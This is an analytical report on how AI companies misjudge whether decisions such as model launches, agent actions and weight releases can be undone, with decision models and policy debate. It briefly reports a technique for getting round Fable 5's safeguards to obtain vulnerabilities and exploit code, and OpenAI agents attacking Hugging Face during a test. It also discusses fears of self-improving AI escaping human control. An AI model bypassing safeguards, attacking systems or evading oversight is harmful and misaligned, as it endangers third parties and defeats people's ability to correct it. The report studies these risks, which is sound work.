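# Misclassifying irreversible AI decisions as reversible, and the opposite error

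## What it means to undo an AI decision, and two ways to misjudge it

AI companies regularly decide whether to release a new model, whether to let an AI agent (a system that takes actions with tools, such as editing files, running code or sending messages) work on its own, and whether to make public what a system can do. Some of these decisions turn out badly, and how much a company should check beforehand depends partly on whether it can undo the decision afterwards. Companies can misjudge this in either direction. If a company wrongly assumes it can undo a decision, it may move too fast and cause lasting harm. The opposite mistake leads it to delay unnecessarily, and it may lose revenue or its lead over competitors.

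The launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model looks at first like an easy case. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using the model, after officials learned of a technique for getting round its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everybody. It notified customers the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the model was off by the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The model came back on 1 July.

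That withdrawal was about as clean as one can be, because customers reach Fable 5 over the internet and hold no copy of it. Anthropic could take it away from what it described as hundreds of millions of people in roughly a day. But switching the model off did not undo the effects of its use over the previous three days. Any code Fable 5 had written stayed where its users had put it, and anyone who had learned of a software vulnerability from it still knew about it.

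In this instance the leftover harm may have been small. The technique came from Amazon researchers, who used it to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was assessing its own product during a dispute with the government, so this claim deserves some skepticism. Fable 5 also came back changed, with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before. Customers also went nineteen days without the model, and restoring it could not undo that loss.

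### Stopping, restoring and compensating

"Undo" can mean at least three things. A company can stop a system, which prevents further harm. It can restore the earlier state of the system or its data, which engineers call rollback. Where it cannot restore something, it can compensate, for example by paying the people who lost out or taking further action to correct the mistake. Anthropic did the first of these within a day. People who call a launch reversible often mean only that the company can stop the system.

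Restoring an earlier state is much harder than stopping a system, and most of the precise thinking about restoration comes from work on agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the information an agent has accumulated from the changes it has made in the outside world. A developer can always cut the information back to an earlier point because it is only data, but can roll back the outside changes only partly, depending on what the agent did. The time and computing power the agent used cannot be recovered.

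*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for restoring the outside world exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants to restore it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file with a saved copy can meet all three requirements. A public launch fails the last one almost by definition, because its purpose is to let outsiders see and use what is launched.

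Even a successful restoration can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit test files, had a later writer change the same files, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later writer's work in all eight such trials. Another method compared the saved copy with both sets of edits. It removed only the agent's change when the two were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve when they were on the same line. These were small tests on artificial files, but the problem is general. For example, a company that withdraws a model after customers have built products on it restores its own earlier state but breaks those products.

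Compensation is an even looser standard. *Can You Undo It?* counts an action as compensable if a known further step can reach an acceptable equivalent of the old state at a cost that is limited and knowable in advance. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a mistaken notification and then a cancellation message. The recipients have still read the first message, which is fine if they did nothing else, but the cancellation doesn't recover any shares they sold because of it.

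In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the party on whose authority the agent acts decides whether the equivalent is acceptable. This works for a firm's own database, but it works badly when the harm falls on someone outside the firm, who may not agree that an apology and a refund have put things right.

An undo command is weak evidence that a decision can be reversed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, because reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a release already published, and cancelling an agent's action does not remove data the agent has already copied.

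### Degrees, timing and severity

If stopping recovers part of a loss, restoration recovers more and compensation covers some of the rest, it is useful to ask how much of the loss a company could recover. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, by the economist Verbruggen (2013), treats reversibility as a scale with absolute irreversibility at one end. A decision's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and how well a substitute can replace what was lost. For most purposes, a single number is enough to describe the reversibility of an AI decision. This report uses the recoverable share, r, which is the fraction of a loss, from 0 to 1, that withdrawing or repairing the decision would recover.

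The recoverable share depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the fault, so it can vary even within one type of action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades an agent's possible actions at a bank. It rates a trade as partially reversible while it can still be cancelled, and settlement, when the money moves, as irreversible. The same bad trade can therefore have very different values of r depending on whether the bank catches it in the first few minutes or the next morning. The same is true of a launch. If the government's order had arrived in September, Fable 5 would have been in use for three months instead of three days.

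Whether an action can be undone also depends on small details of the setting. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab without saving and tried to reopen it. Text in a plain text box came back in the Chromium and Firefox set-ups they tested, but not in their Safari set-up. Text in a richer text editor didn't come back in any of the three. Labelling "close a browser tab" as either reversible or irreversible would therefore sometimes be wrong.

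Reversibility is also separate from severity, though people often confuse the two. An agent that sends a dull email to the wrong colleague can't undo it, but the mistake is trivial. If an agent takes a hospital's booking system offline for an hour, engineers may be able to restore it fully, but patients may have missed treatment in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish reversibility from severity for this reason, and warn that even when someone can compensate for an action, it may hurt people first.

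Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the European Commission to weigh how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" when it considers adding a use of AI to the list of high-risk systems. Under the same clause, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. That is not always true, since people do recover from minor injuries, but the rule makes more sense as an instruction to regulators to lean towards caution where people get hurt.

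### Two errors

A company rarely knows r when it makes a decision. It guesses r, often without noticing, by choosing how much process to put the decision through. Comparing the guess with the true value gives four possible outcomes.

| | The company treats the decision as reversible | The company treats the decision as irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **The company could undo it at acceptable cost** | It acts quickly and corrects mistakes cheaply | **Opposite error:** it waits and pays for a delay it did not need |
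| **The company could not undo much of the harm** | **First error:** it acts quickly and leaves lasting harm | It waits, and the delay is worth its price |

The first error is treating a decision as reversible when much of its harm is permanent. The opposite error is treating a decision as irreversible when the company could have undone it at acceptable cost.

One set of labels can produce both errors. Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets toolmakers attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into reversibility ratings for 481 tools and compared them with a registry of ratings they had drafted themselves. The two sets of ratings differed on whether an agent would need a person's approval to use 61 of the tools. Of these, 20 would need approval only under the registry's ratings, and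 41 only under the ratings based on hints.

If the registry is right, there are 20 errors of the first kind and 41 of the opposite kind, but it may well be wrong. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the registry. Another 67 were more cautious, and six were less cautious. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see the result and who could carry out the repair. One co-author's review can't establish which ratings are correct, but it suggests that people who have thought hard about reversibility can classify the same tool differently.

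The best-known statement of both errors is in the 2015 letter to shareholders by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then chief executive. He distinguished "one-way doors", which are consequential decisions that are nearly or wholly irreversible, from "two-way doors", which a company can walk back through. He wrote that one-way doors call for slow and careful deliberation, and that small groups with good judgment should make the other decisions quickly. He worried that companies make the opposite error as they grow, using the slow process for two-way doors as well, and become slow, timid and less inventive.

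Bezos addressed the first error in a footnote, where he wrote that companies that habitually use the light process to make irreversible decisions "go extinct before they get large". Jena McGregor's article about the letter, *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (Los Angeles Times, 2016), covers his warning about slowness but omits the footnote, so its readers learned about only one of the two errors.

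Bezos called the footnote's case "less interesting" and conceded some survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only the cases that lasted. Anyone who looks at large companies will see plenty of needless caution and very little fatal recklessness, because the reckless companies no longer exist. The observation that big firms suffer mostly from slowness is therefore weak evidence of which error is more common, or more expensive, among all the firms that faced such decisions.

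The footnote also assumes that a careless company will suffer for its carelessness by going out of business. That is roughly right for a retailer choosing warehouse sites. But an AI company can harm people who never bought anything from it, and it may survive and even prosper afterwards, in which case nothing eliminates the careless habit. The losses to count therefore include the harm to those people as well as the failure of the company.

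Under Amazon's 2015 definition, a decision is a two-way door if one can reopen the door and go back through. A later Amazon letter has a stricter definition, under which the company must be able to go back to where it was with "few (if any) ramifications". Being able to pull a model isn't enough to make its launch a two-way door in this stricter sense. The Fable 5 launch easily meets the 2015 definition, but whether it meets the later one depends on what people did with the model in those three days.

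### When waiting pays

Since reversibility comes in degrees, somebody has to say how much of it is enough to justify going ahead. A simple model gives an answer. Suppose a company has a model ready to launch, and suppose that:

- the launch has a serious fault with probability p;
- the fault, if it reaches the public, causes a loss L, counting losses to outsiders as well as to the company;
- withdrawing the model afterwards recovers the share r of that loss;
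- waiting costs D, which covers lost revenue, lost benefits to users and any harm from a rival's gaining the lead;
- if there is a fault, the extra checks that the company does while it waits find it with probability q.

If the company launches now, its expected loss is the chance of a fault times the part of the loss that it cannot recover, or p × (1 − r) × L. If it waits, it pays D for certain. It still runs the risk that the checks miss the fault, which adds p × (1 − q) × (1 − r) × L. Subtracting one from the other, waiting pays when

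p × q × (1 − r) × L > D.

The left side is the permanent harm the company can expect to avoid by waiting. This side of the calculation also accounts for what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

In an invented example, the chance of a fault is 5%, the checks would find it 60% of the time, the loss is $1,000m and the delay costs $10m. Multiplying the first three gives $30m, so the left side is $30m times the share of the loss that is permanent. If withdrawal recovers 90% of the loss (r = 0.9), waiting costs $10m and avoids only $3m of expected harm, so the company should launch. If withdrawal recovers only 20% (r = 0.2), waiting avoids $24m, so the company should wait. The two sides are equal at r = 2/3.

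| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from launching now | $5m | $40m |
| Expected loss from waiting, including the delay | $12m | $26m |
| Better choice | Launch | Wait |
| Expected cost of choosing wrongly | $7m (opposite error) | $14m (first error) |

With these figures, a company that launches believing r is 0.9 when it is really 0.2 loses $14m on average by its mistake. That is twice the $7m lost by a company that believes r is 0.2 when it is really 0.9. Other numbers would give a different ratio, and it is easy to pick ones that make the second error cost more.

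A wrong estimate of r does damage only if it puts the company on the wrong side of the break-even point. A company that thinks withdrawal recovers 95% of the loss, when it really recovers 70%, is badly wrong but should still launch. Mistakes near the break-even point also cost little. Launching when r is really 0.6, for example, costs only $2m in expectation. For most decisions, then, a company only needs to know whether r is above or below the break-even point.

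The break-even share depends heavily on severity, meaning the size of the possible loss. If the possible loss is $10,000m and everything else stays the same, the break-even share rises to about 97%, so a launch that was safe to make at r = 0.9 should be delayed. If the loss is $300m, launching is right even when withdrawal recovers nothing, and many other irreversible decisions are also too small to justify a $10m wait.

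The model makes the strong assumptions that the company fixes any fault it finds at no cost and that waiting can reveal the fault. The second assumption is doubtful for faults that appear only when millions of people use a system in ways its makers didn't expect. Permanent harm is a reason to wait only if the company learns something by waiting. If the checks would find the fault only 10% of the time, for example, waiting isn't worth $10m even at r = 0, because the company would most likely launch the same faulty AI model a little later.

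The rule also treats a 5% chance of losing $1,000m as equivalent to a certain loss of $50m. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1,000m shouldn't treat the two as equal, and neither should anyone making the same comparison with deaths instead of money.

In this model, the opposite error can never cost more than the delay, D, which is $10m here. The first error can cost up to $20m, and more if the loss is larger. That seems to favour caution, but only while delay is cheap. If D were $25m, say because a rival would use the time to get ahead, launching would be the better choice even if withdrawal recovered only a fifth of the loss. Two people can therefore agree about what a company could take back and still disagree about whether it should launch, because one of them thinks waiting costs far more.

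## The case that AI companies call too many decisions reversible

The economic argument for taking irreversible steps slowly began with decisions about wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government choosing whether to preserve a natural area, such as a redwood forest, or develop it. The government doesn't know how much people will value the forest in twenty years. If it preserves the forest, it can change its mind later, but if it lets loggers clear the forest, it can't. Arrow and Fisher showed that adding up expected benefits and costs using only today's information makes logging look better than it is, because the calculation leaves out the chance to act on what the government learns later. Claude Henry reached much the same result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing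 that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average are biased towards the irreversible option.

Neither result depends on a dislike of risk. Both hold for a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome.

### A two-year example

An AI company faces a similar choice when it considers publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Once other people have copied the weights, the company can't recall them.

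In an invented example, publishing a model brings $10m of benefits in the first year whatever happens. In the second year, it brings another $30m if the model is harmless, which has a 70% chance, or a loss of $50m if the model is very useful to criminals, which has a 30% chance. By the end of the first year, the company will know which is true, whether or not it has published.

| | If harmless (70%) | If harmful (30%) | Average |
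|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$40m | −$40m | +$16m |
| Commit now to publishing next year | +$30m | −$50m | +$6m |
| Wait, then publish only if harmless | +$30m | $0 | +$21m |
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company does best by waiting and then deciding whether to publish. Waiting costs $10m in first-year benefits but avoids $15m of expected harm, and that $15m is the option value that ordinary calculations omit. A company will publish now if it compares doing so only with never publishing, because $16m is better than nothing, or only with a fixed plan to publish next year. The rule for when to wait also favors waiting. With r = 0 and a check that always finds the fault, the left side is 0.3 × $50m, or $15m, which is more than the $10m delay cost.

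If the company could recall the weights after a year, it should publish them immediately. It would collect the first-year benefits in either case and avoid the later loss, for an average of $31m. A company that wrongly believes it can recall them will expect $31m but get $16m. It would have got $21m by waiting.

If a year of study would detect a harmful model only half the time, waiting is worth just $13.5m on average, so the company should publish the weights now, even if it can never take them back.

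In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning to regulation. He argued that regulators should be willing to pay extra to avoid irreversible harm while they learn more, much as an investor pays for an option. But he limited this argument to serious losses, since time runs only one way and every loss is therefore irreversible in a trivial sense. Precautions can cause irreversible losses too. A country that cuts greenhouse gas emissions early may buy equipment that it can't resell, even if the threat proves smaller than people feared. When both choices risk a permanent loss, a decision-maker has to compare the sizes of the losses and how much room each choice leaves to use new information.

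### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

The example assumed that the company learns equally well whether or not it publishes, but some faults appear only in wide use. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), combines learning from use and learning from the passage of time in one model. In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. In each period a firm chooses whether to scale the technology up and by how much, but it can never scale it down. A larger scale does more good if the technology is beneficial and more harm if it isn't.

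The firm learns by doing, because scaling up produces information, but this risks locking in a harmful technology. It also learns by waiting, because some effects take time to appear, but this delays the gains from a good technology. Sometimes it may need to do both. A side effect might appear only after many people have used the technology for several months, so neither a brief large trial nor a long small one would reveal it.

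Left to itself, the firm scales up too far because it doesn't bear all the harm or it collects an outsized share of the gains. Suppose that releasing an agent to everybody is equally likely to gain society $100m or cost it $120m, an average loss of $10m. If the firm keeps the whole gain but pays only half the loss, it expects to make $20m, so it goes ahead.

A regulator would like to restrain the firm but can't tell how much more, if anything, the firm knows about its own product, and may not know exactly what the firm wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case result across every way the firm might learn and every degree to which it might discount harm to others. They let the regulator use taxes, caps or a mixture.

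The best policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology, using only what it knows. For example, it might let 10,000 people use an agent in the first quarter and a million in the second, but hold the number at 10,000 if something alarming turned up in the first quarter. The regulator then imposes this plan on the firm as an upper limit. The firm pays no tax below the limit and may not exceed it.

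The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, because in the worst case the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. It then shows that the ceiling always does at least this well. If the firm stays below the ceiling, it has either learned something discouraging or decided to wait for more news. Society benefits when the firm chooses to hold back, because the firm is keener to scale up than society is.

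Taxes on research can fail badly, for a reason that matters for AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) works out the worst way for a firm to learn under a policy such as a steady tax. The firm learns nothing at first. After that it can receive only bad news, so each month without any makes it slightly more hopeful, just enough to justify continuing, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would prefer to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that it can make the loss to society arbitrarily large. They think it likely where harm comes from rare, extreme events such as a pandemic or a market crash, because every month without a disaster looks like evidence of safety.

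This is one way a sensible AI company could make the first error. After a launch where nothing terrible happens, the company becomes more confident that it could correct whatever goes wrong next time. But if the danger is a rare disaster, a run of uneventful launches provides little evidence about whether the company could repair the damage.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if there are finitely many possible scales, only the adaptive limit both has the full worst-case guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it partway through. In an extension, waiting gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it. The best policy is still a speed limit, assuming that harms are no easier to fix at larger scales. These results don't show that a speed limit is best on average, and a regulator who knew exactly how a firm learned might do better with a policy designed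 for that firm.

### What the models leave out

Both models assume that the firm can't go backwards. In the 2024 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo defend this assumption for research by saying that "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". That is hard to dispute as a claim about knowledge, but a society can know how to build a weapon without suffering the harm it could do, and can restrict who has one.

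The 2026 model also covers deployment, where the assumption of irreversibility is less plausible because it rules out withdrawals like that of Fable 5. If a firm could fully undo a deployment at little cost, it could launch widely, learn quickly and withdraw if necessary, so a regulator would have little reason to slow it down for the sake of learning. The theorems therefore show how to regulate irreversible steps, but not which AI decisions are irreversible.

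The models also contain only one firm. Suppose a regulator holds one company at 10,000 users while a competitor abroad releases an equally dangerous agent to 100 million people. The first company bears the whole delay cost, but the competitor has already made the choice that waiting was meant to keep open for society. In the waiting rule, competition raises the delay cost D and reduces the harm that waiting avoids. A limit on every developer removes this problem, but a limit on only the most careful developers might make it worse.

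Both papers also assume that the regulator shares society's interests, which may not be true of real regulators. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

### The argument for pacing

In 2026, several people who run AI companies began to argue for pacing, which means slowing AI development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July. Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months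 a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned with human intentions, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Using an AI model to help train the next one may be harder to reverse than it looks. The company can stop the training run or delete the new model, but only if it notices that something is wrong. Amodei fears that self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control these systems. If it did, the recoverable share r would be low because nobody would see the fault in time or nobody could still act on it, even though deleting a model's files would be as easy as ever.

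This puts the dangerous decision well before any public launch. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, begin using it internally, and release it. Authorities could block any of these steps if the risk were unacceptable. A company with a much more capable new model would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.

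The waiting period resembles an adaptive speed limit, since the agency can hold a company back if what it learns is worrying. Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), says that even this prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one, and gives human researchers more time to study the new model. Under the waiting rule, a two-week delay can be worthwhile even if it reveals few faults, because little is lost by waiting, but it is too short to catch a fault that takes three months to find.

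Amodei had already joined employees from across the industry who wanted a way to slow the whole field down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research done by AI could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the field's pace.

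This argument is about the option value of being able to slow down. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, so someone who thought a slowdown was premature could still sign. If a slowdown later proves necessary and nobody has worked out how to verify one, it may be too late to start working that out. Their request also addresses the problem of rivals more directly than the economists' models do, but doesn't solve it. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

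OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, are concerned with a different irreversible step, the loss of human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up humanity's control over its future. Losing that control would be irreversible in an especially strong sense, because people would no longer decide whether to reverse it.

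Altman and Brockman therefore propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they want the test to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal broadly resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's ceiling, which also rises with knowledge, but it doesn't include their regulator. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

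### Why not stop altogether?

Even if handing AI research to AI is hard to take back, Amodei rejects a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would mostly not apply if every country paused together. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, he thinks a broad pause is unlikely in the near future, because it would be hard to verify and some countries might cheat. AI's benefits would still be a reason against a universal pause, and some of them can't be recovered later. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards.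 Though he wants more precaution, he is making Sunstein's point that precaution can also cause irreversible losses.

The promise to stop if safety looks impossible is harder to rely on. It protects people only if the company recognises the danger while it can still stop, and Amodei fears self-improvement could prevent that. The company would also lose revenue if it stopped.

Olle Häggström, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks pacing is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver ought to stop. Amodei's first essay seemed to him to suggest slowing to 50. After reading the second, Häggström (2026) revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, might follow once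 self-improvement takes off. A 14-day waiting period for each would add twelve weeks in total.

The analogy is persuasive if one assumes, as it does, that a cliff is nearby. But a driver who stops in fog loses only time and can wait for it to clear. Stopping AI development would also stop some of the learning, and it wouldn't remove the danger if other developers continued.

### Have the alarms been wrong before?

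One objection is that people have heard such warnings for years and little has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says the message has been the same since 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. It also notes that Amodei's second essay came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that outsiders cannot independently check the delay to Anthropic's next model that he announced in it.

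Even people who favour limits concede part of this. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo say the call seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the most vocal people in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Had governments enforced a long pause in 2023, they would probably have made the opposite error of treating a reversible decision as irreversible.

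Amodei replies that waiting is more useful now than it was in 2023. Back then, he argues, nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can do these things, and researchers can learn from them how AI goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

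This reply fits the theory well. Waiting had little value in 2023 because researchers would have learned little from it, and they learned a lot by going ahead, at modest risk. A well-designed adaptive limit would have been loose then and could be much tighter now. This doesn't show that Amodei has picked the right moment to tighten it, and people with the same concerns could have said in 2023 that there was plenty to learn from the models of the day.

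The lack of disasters is still strong evidence against predictions of frequent harm, but it is very weak evidence against fears of something rare and enormous. Suppose one person thinks that each major launch has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Ten launches without a disaster are about 32 times as likely if the second person is right, so the first should change their mind. But if the two estimates are 1% and 0.1%, the same record is only about 1.1 times as likely under the lower one, which gives the first person little reason to change their mind.

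It also makes the second group's warnings hard to refute, so the group needs to support them with another kind of evidence. Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as a warning of what more capable agents could do. A sceptic can reply that the attack did little lasting damage, as one would expect if companies can usually recover from their mistakes.

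## The case that AI companies call too many decisions irreversible

Accelerationists, who want companies to develop and release AI faster, think that most of the worry about permanent harm is misplaced. They expect a faulty release to do limited damage and lead to a fix, while the damage from delay goes unnoticed. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back until they know an action is safe, among his enemies, and wrote that it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire".

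American politicians have taken up the argument. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that people who meet to discuss a new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse", according to The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). In September 2026, after Amodei had called for pacing, President Donald Trump promised to "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

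These statements run together four claims:

- people find and fix most of a technology's faults only by using it;
- heavy review spreads to decisions that don't need it;
- delay withholds benefits that nobody can later give back to the people who needed them;
- whoever loses the lead in AI may never regain it.

Somebody can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, because they affect different parts of the waiting rule. If tests before a launch reveal little, q is small and waiting achieves little. If review spreads, companies incur the loss from delay, D, on decisions where little permanent harm is at stake. Lost benefits and a lost lead both increase D. Only the claim about fixing faults after launch depends much on r, so much of the accelerationist case would hold even if launches turned out to be hard to undo.

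### Where the accelerationists differ

Andreessen treats "risk management" and "trust and safety" as slogans of a campaign against technology. The politicians are milder. Vance said his position didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", and Hodges (2025) quotes the remark with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Johnson thinks AI companies can regulate themselves, but also wants independent auditors and more transparency.

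An accord that Trump signed with six technology executives calls for much the same. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though its text allows that laws may follow. Trump and Johnson therefore object mainly to the government slowing companies down, and much less to checks on the companies' work.

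All of them have something to gain. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Trump benefits politically from the growth and rising share prices that data-centre construction has brought, although Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes that data centres have also become a problem in the midterm campaigns. The investor Michael Burry, quoted by Asianet Newsable, made a similar charge against supporters of a slowdown, calling their proposals self-serving because a slower race helps the companies already ahead.

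### Finding faults through use

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. He argues that technologies rarely become safe through long pauses to deliberate. Planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because many people used them, problems appeared, and engineers fixed those problems in the next version. He thinks AI is becoming safer in the same way, since models have become better at doing what users want and at following their safety guidelines.

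These examples don't require the harm to be reversible. Deaths in an air crash are irreversible, but a crash kills a limited number of people and investigators can still find the cause. Learning from use can work even at r = 0 if each failure is small compared with the value of the lesson and somebody is left to apply it. It also works better when people have time to absorb one lesson before the next, which makes it an odd reason to develop AI faster. Someone who accepted this argument might release each model promptly but leave longer gaps between models.

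OpenAI has turned the idea into a doctrine called iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use each one. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early OpenAI statement of the doctrine, describes the aim as avoiding situations where there is only "one shot to get it right". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and concluded that society should face AI's problems gradually, while the stakes are fairly low.

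OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) explains why the company used to treat its systems with "outsized caution", giving its decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. It expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Weaker systems would then teach little about the one that mattered, so the best way to prepare was to practise being cautious with them. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, in which it makes the next one safe by learning from the current one. If that is right, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

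Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history, arguing that GPT-2's staged release was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. His more serious complaint is about the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that he thinks the new account tilts OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company with that standard would sometimes launch a model when it should wait under the waiting rule, because a 5% chance of a permanent disaster isn't incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

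### What iterative deployment assumes about r

OpenAI's doctrine depends on the recoverable share, but OpenAI gives no figure for it. Holding a model back also delays what a company would learn from users, and the delay cost should include this. In the invented launch example where withdrawal recovered 20% of the loss, waiting cost $10m and avoided $24m of expected harm. Suppose the company would also learn from launching now how to prevent $20m of harm from its next model, and couldn't learn this in time any other way. Waiting then costs $30m, so the company should launch. But if the possible loss were $10,000m instead of $1,000m, waiting would avoid $240m of expected harm, so the company should wait.

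Iterative deployment therefore makes sense when each step risks only a loss that people can repair or absorb, and when current models have similar faults to future ones. OpenAI concedes that both conditions may fail. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" and lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes. For models too risky to release widely, it suggests giving access only to trusted users, or releasing only technologies that the AI has developed.

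The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless developers change course, thinks these concessions should count for far more. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. OpenAI, facing the same uncertainty, proposes instead to work things out as it goes. MIRI is clearly right about a release that could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from it. But OpenAI's argument may be right about this year's model and wrong about a later one, and the company has to notice the change before it launches the later one.

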